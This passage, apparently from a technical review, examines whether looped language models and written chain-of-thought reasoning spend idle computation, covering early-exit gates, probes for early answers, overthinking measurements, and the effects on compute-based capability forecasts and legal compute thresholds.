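Zhu and colleagues provide evidence for the latter. When a transformer processes a token, it stores keys and values, which are numbers that attention uses when the model processes later tokens. Ouro normally stores a separate set for each loop. When the researchers kept only the set from loop 1 while the model wrote its answer, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.9 to 18.7 percent. Keeping only the set from loop 4 left accuracy at 78.9 percent. Later loops may therefore matter to the rest of the text even at tokens where the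 model's top word settled in loop 1. However, part of the drop may come from making loops 2 to 4 use data in loop 1's format.

Actual savings depend on the software. Pagadala inspected Ouro's released code and found that it runs every loop, then uses the gate to choose which loop's state to turn into a prediction, so it saves no compute. Raschka reported the same in September 2026. Popescu and colleagues list speedups of 1.24 to 1.58 times for Ouro-1.4B's gate, but the running times in their table are almost exactly proportional to the average number of loops, and the paper in places calls these times estimates. The speedups probably show what an implementation that did stop early could save.

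Even such an implementation would save less when it serves many users at once. Servers usually process tokens from many texts together, and the batch runs until its slowest token stops. If each token has a 90 percent chance of stopping before the last loop, and the tokens are independent, all 32 tokens in a batch stop early only 0.9³² ≈ 3 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues measured this effect in one of their own models, which has 370 million parameters. On average, the gate predicted 4.1 loops and individual tokens stopped after 2.8, but a batch of 32 ran for 4.4. For Ouro-2.6B, at a threshold that preserved its quality, individual tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops, while a batch of 32 skipped about 1 percent.

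Processing one text at a time avoids the wait, but when a token stops early, the model never computes its keys and values for the skipped loops. In the models that Wu and colleagues trained, leaving out these keys and values canceled the gate's advantage, while copying the last ones computed for that token preserved most of the advantage. Copying worked less well in Ouro when tokens stopped very early.

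Another option is to fill a stopped token's place in the batch with a token from another text. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a scheduler for running tokens at different depths, which needs one loop's notice before a token stops. The researchers trained a second gate for Ouro to predict this, and it closely matched the original gate. Because it predicts one loop ahead, the second gate can't stop a token before loop 2. The researchers say Ouro doesn't exit that early anyway, but models with fewer loops might lose some of their savings.

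### When the average hides a loss

An early exit can look harmless because few questions need the late loops. In a made-up example, a test has 980 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and the model can run up to four loops.

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four loops for every question | 882 of 980 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 89.4% | 4.00 |
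| Two loops for every question | 882 of 980 (90%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 88.5% | 2.00 |
| Two for easy questions, four for hard ones | 882 of 980 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 89.4% | 2.04 |

Stopping after two loops halves the looped computation and lowers the overall score by only 0.9 points, so it would pass a rule that allows a loss of one point. But the model then fails three-quarters of the hard questions it used to get right. The last row shows that an exit rule that identifies the hard questions could avoid the whole loss by using an extra 1 percent of the original computation. If the exit rule misses them, the overall score will barely drop, so a tester needs enough hard questions to measure accuracy on them separately.

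*LoopCD* (2026) reports that the top word changes late in the run at about 2.5 percent of positions in Huginn's correct GSM8K solutions. If such changes were independent, a 100-token solution would have a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. Many may be harmless changes of wording, but a single wrong digit can make the solution incorrect.

A threshold that is safe on one set of questions may also fail on another. Pagadala's trained predictor stayed within one point of full accuracy on all three benchmarks in the main test. But on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations that was not used to choose the thresholds, it stopped early on most questions and lost 3.3 points. Ouro's own gate stayed within one point of full accuracy on Social IQa.

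## Cutting written reasoning short

Written reasoning is the easiest kind of extra depth to remove. A tester can delete everything after a chosen sentence, ask the model for its answer, and compare that with the answer it gave after the full chain of thought. Often the model can give the same answer long before the end of its reasoning. Sometimes this is because the remaining text didn't contribute to the answer, but an answer can be available early for other reasons.

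### Three ways to look for an early answer

1. *Forced answering.* Cut the chain of thought at some point, add the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase like "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model answers. Repeat this at many points along the same chain.
2. *Answer probe.* Train a small classifier to predict the model's final answer from its activations, the internal states it produced while writing the text so far.
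3. *Reader model.* Show another language model the text so far and ask which answer, if any, the writer has settled on.

Each method is scored against the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The methods are most informative when they disagree. Suppose a tenth of the way through a chain, forced answering and the probe both give the final answer, B, but the reader model can't infer an answer from the text. The model could then already answer B, though its text didn't show it. If all the methods give B at the same point, the text shows the answer as early as the internal state does. If only the probe gives B, the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but either the model can't yet use it or the sudden cut has disrupted its response.

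### Performative reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied these methods to GPT-OSS-120B and to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still deciding. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

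On MMLU, forced answering and the probe matched R1's final answer with high accuracy from the start, while the reader model needed much more text. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose at 20 points along the chain and averaged the differences between methods. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80 to 95 percent over the whole chain and the reader's rises from 30 to 90, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, and the gap is 0.45.

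| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Because the measure compares slopes, it ignores a constant lead. If the probe rose from 40 to 80 percent and the reader from 20 to 60, the gap would be zero even though the probe was 20 points ahead throughout. R1's gap of 0.012 therefore doesn't show that its text revealed everything the activations did. The reader was also told to reply "N/A" until the text pointed to an answer, so it would fail on a text that contained all the working but no conclusion.

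The researchers then stopped R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. They report that this saved up to 80 percent of tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. At thresholds that kept 97 percent of the original accuracy, it saved 68 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond. So R1 could do without half its text with little loss of accuracy even on GPQA-Diamond, where the gap was almost zero. The gap shows whether the text reveals the answer as it forms, but not how much text the model needs.

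Some of the apparent deliberation seems to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from the beginning and stayed there. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations made up 2.0 percent of the steps in those responses and 4.5 percent in the rest. According to the paper's summary, such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but that is too strong when the rate is only about twice as high. The timing also varied by dataset and model. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the change in wording tended to come before the shift.

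Whether reasoning is performative also depends on what the model already knows. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on distilled models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence to find out where it settles. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. For each sentence i, they recorded the model's confidence p(i) in its forced answer and calculated how much that sentence had raised it:

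Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i−1)

The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises the confidence the most. For example, if the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.22, 0.25, 0.90, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.93 after each of the first six sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises the confidence by 0.65.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence of a sharp transition. The definition alone doesn't guarantee one, because every chain has a largest rise. After the boundary, confidence always stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. Gemma usually reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its tokens and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent, depending on the task. Before the boundary, the models often gave other answers with fairly high confidence and later dropped them, so the early text helped them reach their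 final answers.

For these figures, Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removes many of the easy questions on which R1 looked most performative, and it ensures that confidence rises substantially somewhere in each remaining chain.

They also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, to see which part of the text mattered. The table shows how often the final answer stayed the same.

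| Share of numbers changed | In the text up to the boundary | In the text after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text up to the boundary clearly matters more than the text after it, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model could not detect the errors. The later text also has some influence, since changing half its numbers changed 28 percent of the answers.

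Finally, they trained a probe to detect when the model had passed the boundary and stopped the chain there. This cut chains by up to 55 percent in the median case, but the loss in accuracy varied. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal preserved 89 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's full accuracy and saved 39 percent of tokens. Stopping only after five signals in a row preserved 98 percent and saved 26 percent. On logic puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent, while token use fell by only 6 percent.

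### Short solutions and copied answers

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found almost no early answers in two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Garcia let them write solutions to 200 GSM8K word problems and forced an answer after each step. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Question only | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
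| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |

After the first step, each model could answer less than 5 percent of the problems it eventually got right. This rules out the idea that models generally have the answer before they write, but it doesn't contradict the findings on R1 or the commitment boundary. GSM8K problems take several calculations, and a model that writes little else can't have the answer after one of them. A reasoning model may do the same calculations and then write several times as many tokens checking the result, so a larger share of its text comes after the answer.

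Garcia also found a flaw in a popular way of testing which steps matter, where researchers alter some steps in a finished solution, give it to a model and see whether its answer changes. Altering the last third of standard GSM8K solutions cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, while altering the first or middle third did not lower it. Most of that drop came from the solutions' last line, which states the answer, as in "The answer is 24". Without that line, altering the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the larger drop is not evidence that the important reasoning happens at the end.

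The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Another experiment on Qwen2.5-3B varied the steps and the answer line separately:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100% correct | 40% correct |
| Wrong steps | 95% correct | 2% correct |

This is the answer-text confound, in which the test finds where the text states the answer rather than where the model works it out. The confound is weaker in larger models. Given correct steps and a wrong last line, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 1 percent. As controls, Garcia recommends checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, finding where the text states the answer, and altering the beginning, middle and end of the text separately. Repeating the test without the stated answer then shows how much of the effect was copying.

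The confound may also affect the number-changing test on GPT-OSS-20B. The boundary sentence is probably often the one that first states the answer, so changing a number there could change the answer directly. Forced answering has the same weakness, since a model that has just written "so x = 12" can answer 12 by copying it.

### Counting tokens after the peak

Researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it continues after it has stopped helping or has begun to do harm. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured it in six open models. Each model wrote 16 reasoning chains for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers cut each chain about every 256 tokens, generated 16 answers at every cut and found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3 percent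 of the reasoning tokens came after this peak, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the chain than at the peak.

Chance inflates both numbers, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 percent at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will show about 73 percent on average, so accuracy will appear to fall by 23 points although nothing has changed. Guan and colleagues tested how the number of answers affects their results. With 4 per cut, 74.7 percent of tokens came after the peak and the drop was 11.07 points. Both figures were still shrinking when the number of answers reached 16, so the true values are probably lower. Noise may also help explain why the drop was 17.0 points on GPQA-Diamond but 1.8 on MATH-500, where the models were right about 95 percent of the time and there was little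 room for chance variation.

Another problem is that each forced answer could be up to 4,096 tokens long, which is enough to solve many problems from scratch. Even with all its reasoning deleted, the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model got 82 percent of MATH-500 right. Tokens in the answer didn't count as reasoning, so an early peak may only mean that the model did the remaining work in its answer.

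*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) reports that this 7-billion-parameter model needed only 256 reasoning tokens to reach 95 percent of its unlimited accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. The same objection applies to this finding. The experiment limited only the reasoning, so the model could keep working in its answer. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the same model when it skips the reasoning phase. The model still wrote 1,020 tokens per MATH-500 problem and scored 80 percent, against 92 percent with reasoning. On AIME 2024, its score fell from 50 to 17 percent. In Oladri and colleagues' experiment, the model scored only 62.5 percent on MATH-500 even with unlimited reasoning, so something other than a lack of reasoning may have been holding it back.

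Reasoning text can also be useless when the model has not reached an answer early. In the same study, 43.5 percent of the model's chains on AIME problems did not finish within 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5 percent of these led to a correct answer. The unfinished chains accounted for about two-thirds of the tokens generated on that test.

### Why an early answer doesn't make the rest idle

The title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a natural interpretation of early answers, but that interpretation can be wrong for four reasons.

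*Later steps may correct the answer.* Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1's probe reached 90 percent confidence in an option that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1's reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and R1 changed its answer. Stopping at 90 percent confidence would have kept the mistake. Most checks find nothing, so a single chain rarely shows their value. If checking corrects 3 answers in 100, removing it leaves the other 97 unchanged but lowers accuracy by 3 points.

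*A guess may match the result of a derivation.* On a question with four options, a model might favor B with 55 percent confidence at first and 98 percent after working through the problem. Forcing an answer at either point gives B, so the test misses that reasoning turned a weak guess into a reliable answer. Open-ended questions reduce this problem. With no reasoning, the six models that Guan and colleagues tested averaged 37 percent on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, where guessing scores 25 percent, but 13 percent on AIME problems, where guessing scores almost nothing.

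*A probe may detect a first impression rather than a decision.* Such an impression could still match the answer most of the time. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models just before the models began to reason about yes-or-no questions. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the most.

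Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal states along the direction that the probe had found. This changed more answers than pushing equally hard in random directions, so the direction influences the answer. But they pushed at every token of the reasoning, so the experiment can't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. Replacing the models' written reasoning about historical anachronisms with a misleading version also changed more than half of each model's answers, even though probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

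Early signals about actions are similar. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether two reasoning models would call a software tool before the models had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the reasoning over 80 percent of the time. In the other cases, fewer than a fifth, the decision may have changed while the model was writing.

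A probe may also detect a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. Using activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 97 percent of the time and the second 22 percent, barely above the 19 percent expected by chance. But with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate. The findings on R1 also come mainly from MMLU, so upcoming words probably don't explain them, but a tester has to check this for each model and task.

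*Forced answering adds computation.* The model can use the inserted phrase and the tokens of its answer to finish a calculation. A correct forced answer shows that the model can produce the answer when asked, not that it had already done so. A probe avoids this computation, but it may read information the model isn't using. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a model would give if asked usually settled on the correct one only near the end of its reasoning. The paper recommends checking probes against that answer, testing whether the answer persists, and intervening on the model.

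### Comparing stopping with continuing

The most useful comparison is between stopping and continuing from the same point in the reasoning. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measure the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops at that point and the probability that the final answer is correct if it continues. They estimate the second by letting the model continue several times from the same text. The difference between the two probabilities is the accuracy gained or lost by stopping.

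Deciding whether to stop a chain of reasoning early requires both the probability that the model would be correct if it answered now and the probability that it would be correct if it continued. Suppose two chains each have a 50 percent chance of ending in a correct answer, but answering now would be correct 75 percent of the time for the first and 25 percent for the second. Stopping raises accuracy on the first chain and lowers it on the second, but a probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be correct gives both the same score.

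Zhou and colleagues used this design on the distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took 379 MATH-500 chains at the first checkpoint where the forced answer was correct and continued each one four times. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and on average continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The later text was therefore unnecessary in nearly all these chains and harmful in a few. But finding these checkpoints required the answer key. In another test, a rule that stopped when successive forced answers agreed saved about 40 percent of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 77.3 to 65.5 percent.

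They also showed that a forced answer can be a poor predictor of the answer the model would eventually reach. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2 percent of the time when it had to answer at once, but 93.6 percent of the time when it could continue reasoning, about the same as without the inserted sentence.

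Accuracy curves can hide the benefit of continuing, because easy problems finish first. Among chains still running, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the same chains from one checkpoint to the next, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it rose by 20.0. This selection may also partly explain why longer answers tend to be less accurate. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the correct answers would have gained only 1.8 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one, close to the 1.8-point drop that Guan and colleagues found on MATH-500.

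A test that separates idle text from the alternatives could combine this comparison with several controls:

1. Use open-ended questions, keep all the chains, and measure accuracy without any reasoning.
2. At each cut, sample several forced answers of a few tokens each, as well as several continuations from the same text.
3. Repeat the forced answers with any stated answer removed from the text.
4. Replace the rest of the chain with meaningless filler of the same length, to find out whether the model needs its content or only the extra computation.
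5. Choose the stopping points with one set of answers and measure accuracy with another.

If short forced answers are as accurate and reliable as the continuations, on both hard and easy questions, the rest of the text isn't helping that model answer. If they are worse but adding filler makes them as good, the model needed the computation but not the words. The tester can also use a probe at each cut, provided they train another to predict the next candidate the model will name.

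Researchers can also make a model write less without cutting it off. Tu and colleagues lowered the probability of words that introduce reconsideration, such as "wait", by an amount that depended on a small predictor's estimate of how much reasoning remained. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model wrote 16 to 39 percent fewer tokens on six mathematics tests and scored at least as well on all of them. An earlier method that suppresses such words throughout the chain shortened the AIME 2024 solutions by 44 percent, but the score fell from 50 to 40 percent, a loss of three questions out of 30.

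## What idle computation does to compute-based forecasts

Many forecasters use compute as a stand-in for capability, so they may misjudge a model that uses compute on loops or text its answer doesn't need.

### From operations to a forecast

A typical compute-based forecast has three steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it took to train each existing model.
2. Measure what those models can do, and fit a trend that links capability to operations.
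3. Estimate how many operations future developers will be able to afford, and extend the trend to that number.

For the first step, there is a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of training operations, D is the number of training tokens, and N is the number of weights the model uses for each token. Running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token. Training takes three times as many, because the training signal also has to travel back through the layers.

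If a developer keeps these numbers secret, forecasters can instead estimate training operations by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and a typical chip speed. That method can miss differences in efficiency. For example, it would give the same estimate for Loopie and the ordinary model that Gao and colleagues matched to it by training time, although Loopie did 1.42 times as much arithmetic.

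For the second step, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. The method makes no assumption about how capability grows with compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, combining this scale with data on training compute shows that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

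In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete as a function of training compute and algorithms. They derive that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute, since both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

Compute-based forecasts start from the number of operations a model performs. Some of those operations may not affect the answer, and others may affect it without making the model more capable. When Huginn answered word problems without writing out its reasoning, going from 8 loops to 256 multiplied the layer executions by about 29 but did not increase the number of correct answers. In Ouro-2.6B, loops 5 to 8 made the answers to olympiad problems worse.

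### One looped model, three counts

Suppose a model uses 1 billion weights once per token and loops another 3 billion four times, and its developer trains it on a trillion tokens. There are at least three ways to count its weights:

| What one counts | Weights, in billions | 6 × weights × tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each stored weight once | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Every use of a weight | 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 | 7.8 × 10²² |
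| Distinct weights of equal worth, with φ = 0.46 | 1 + 4^0.46 × 3 ≈ 6.7 | 4.0 × 10²² |

Counting each stored weight once understates the looped model's operations by a factor of 3.25. Counting each weight every time it is used gives the right number, but a forecaster who looked up that number on a trend for ordinary models would overestimate the looped model's performance. By Schwethelm and colleagues' fitted formula, the looped model predicts text only about as well as an ordinary model with 6.7 billion weights trained on the same tokens. That ordinary model would need about half the operations.

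The difference between 13 and 6.7 isn't idle computation, since the model may still need every loop for its answers.

Counting how many times each weight is used can also overestimate training compute. If the training signal reaches only the last two loops, the first two take 2 operations per weight instead of 6. The total per token is then 6 × 1 + 3 × (2 + 2 + 6 + 6) = 54 billion operations, not 78 billion.

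This error is small by the standards of AI forecasting. Treating a model with an effective size of 6.7 billion weights as one with 13 billion overstates its compute by a factor of 1.95. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability sixfold every year, that factor equals about four and a half months of progress.

### Using the exponent outside its experiments

The estimate of 6.7 billion is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for φ gives a range of 6.3 to 7.3 billion. Truncated backpropagation lowers the estimate to 6.1 billion, hyperconnections raise it to 8.4 billion, and the exponent for reading comprehension gives 9.0 billion. The example is also unusual because its looped layers hold three times as many weights as its other layers. In the four-loop models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained, the two groups held about the same number.

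The small scale of the experiments is a bigger problem. The main experiments used between 4.6 × 10¹⁷ and 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per model, and the largest check used about 4 × 10²⁰. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 250,000 times larger than that check. In the main experiments, the disadvantage of looping was larger at small budgets and almost constant between the two largest budgets. This is mildly reassuring, but the disadvantage could still change over the next five orders of magnitude.

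There are general reasons to expect such changes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In one invented example, a design saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson is writing about algorithms in general, so applying this to looping is an inference. In *SMELT*, the savings from looping did seem to grow with the budget, though the uncertainty was large.

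The exponent is therefore most useful as a warning that the number of operations can differ from their worth by a factor of about two. Forecasters shouldn't use it to convert a frontier model's compute into a precise capability estimate.

### Why constant waste cancels out

The argument against compute-based forecasts is that if much of a model's computation is idle, the number of operations overstates what the model can do, so forecasts that rely on this number will be too high.

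But forecasters don't usually assume that every operation is useful. They fit their trend to what models actually achieved, waste included. Let u be the share of operations that contribute to capability, and suppose that capability K rises by b points with every tenfold increase in useful operations:

K = a + b · log₁₀(u × C) = (a + b · log₁₀ u) + b · log₁₀ C

If u is constant, it only changes the part in brackets, which the forecaster estimates from the data anyway. Suppose half of all operations are useless, and models score 100 points with 10²⁴ operations and 110 with 10²⁵. The trend predicts 120 points with 10²⁶. If half the operations in the new run are useless too, the prediction is correct even if the forecaster doesn't know about the waste.

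A steady change in the useful share also cancels out. If the share shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, useful operations grow by a factor of 8 instead of 10, and scores rise by 9 points instead of 10. The forecaster measures a slope of 9, and extending it gives the correct forecast as long as the share keeps shrinking at the same rate.

Forecasts go wrong when the useful share departs from its past pattern. In the 10²⁶ run, the model scores 117 points if a quarter of the operations are useful instead of half, and 123 if all of them are. Halving or doubling the useful share changes the score by only 3 points in this example, less than a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

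This reply seems convincing for trends fitted to measured capability, but it doesn't apply to every forecast that uses compute. Some forecasters compare the number of operations a model performs with an estimate of the number the human brain performs. That comparison doesn't correct for wasted operations, so the share that is useful matters even if it never changes.

### Changes in both directions

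Developers can raise capability without more compute by using a model's existing depth better. In the example model, raising φ from 0.46 to 0.65 increases its effective size from 6.7 to 8.4 billion weights with the same number of loops. Training models to use written reasoning better could have a similar effect. A forecaster who extended the old trend would then underestimate capability.

Compute-based forecasts will instead be too high if developers add loops or tokens beyond the plateau. Suppose they double the number of loops in training and the model doesn't improve. Its training compute nearly doubles, because most of its operations are in the loop, and a forecaster who saw only the compute figure would wrongly expect a more capable model. Because the extra computation costs money, developers probably won't keep adding it for long, but they may not notice that it is useless until they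 have paid for it.

In historical data, a change in how models use depth is hard to distinguish from other kinds of progress. The sixfold yearly gain that Epoch AI describes includes everything that raises capability other than training compute, so gains from better use of depth would be counted as software progress, along with gains from better data.

Data may account for much of that gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models that combined designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 24 percent a year. Any gain from better use of layers would be part of that 3.7. The experiments covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text,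 so they leave out gains from written reasoning.

### Same base, higher scores

Recent data from the largest developers suggest that written reasoning has changed how much capability a given amount of pretraining provides. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), using the company's own figures. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and be helpful.

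The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reproduced many of the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
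| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so the table allows comparisons only within each company. OpenAI's o1 has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

o1 and o3 may lead because they use depth better, but this is an inference from the fact that they write out their reasoning before they answer. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which also takes compute and can teach a model skills unrelated to longer reasoning. A fairer test of depth use would compare the models at several fixed numbers of written tokens.

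Loss avoids part of the problem with counting operations because it measures how well a model predicts text, which idle layers or loops don't improve. But overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that written reasoning doesn't reduce measured perplexity. Loss therefore reflects the useful depth inside a model but not the depth the model gains by writing out its reasoning.

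### A break in one trend but not the other

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives a range of 4 to 10 for this factor, depending on how the trend is fitted. Capability indexes did not show a matching acceleration.

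In a note of December 5, 2026, METR researchers suggested an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models also differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

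This could hide the break. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, 3 from better pretraining and 12 from better use of written tokens. If the contributions change to 10 and 5, the index still rises 15 points a year, although pretraining contributes more than three times as much as before.

This is the most direct discussion of depth use in recent forecasting work, since output tokens are one source of depth. But it is a hypothesis, and METR's notes get less review than its research reports. It also concerns how much models gain from extra tokens, not how many are idle.

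Earlier evidence fits the idea that written reasoning can change a trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. In a related analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions after preparing the data in four different ways. It did this partly to make sure that more frequent releases hadn't created an apparent speed-up.

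The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in December 2026 that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, about two, but only in late 2025. Each company may have had a single jump when it began large-scale training in reasoning. If so, the two jumps would not be stages of an ongoing acceleration.

Other explanations don't involve depth. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes OpenAI's loss break to repaired pretraining problems, two years of accumulated research and spare compute. These would explain why the loss fell faster, but not why the capability indexes didn't show a matching improvement.

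### Compute at run time

Total compute includes inference as well as training, and inference compute grows with the length of the answer. A 1,000-token answer from the example model takes about 2 × 13 billion × 1,000 = 2.6 × 10¹³ operations, excluding the prompt, and a 10,000-token answer takes ten times as many. A forecast based only on training compute predicts the same capability at both lengths. If longer answers are better, the forecast applies only to the token budget the benchmark allowed.

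Token limits can hide much of what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that no tested model could complete a particular simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks use up a fixed budget first, so a model may fail them only because it ran out of tokens. The institute also found that higher budgets reveal faster progress at the frontier, so a fixed budget can distort the slope of a trend as well as its level.

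These results don't show that a model needed 30 million tokens of sequential reasoning, because an agent can also use tokens on failed attempts and on reading command output, and some of that computation may be idle. To see whether the useful share is changing, forecasters could run each generation of models at the same series of token budgets, and at several loop counts where possible. If newer models reach a given score with far fewer tokens, or keep improving at budgets where older ones leveled off, the old relation between run-time compute and capability no longer holds.

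### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers also use compute to decide which models need oversight. Barnett (2025) explains that proposed compute thresholds can trigger reporting, monitoring or a ban on training. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

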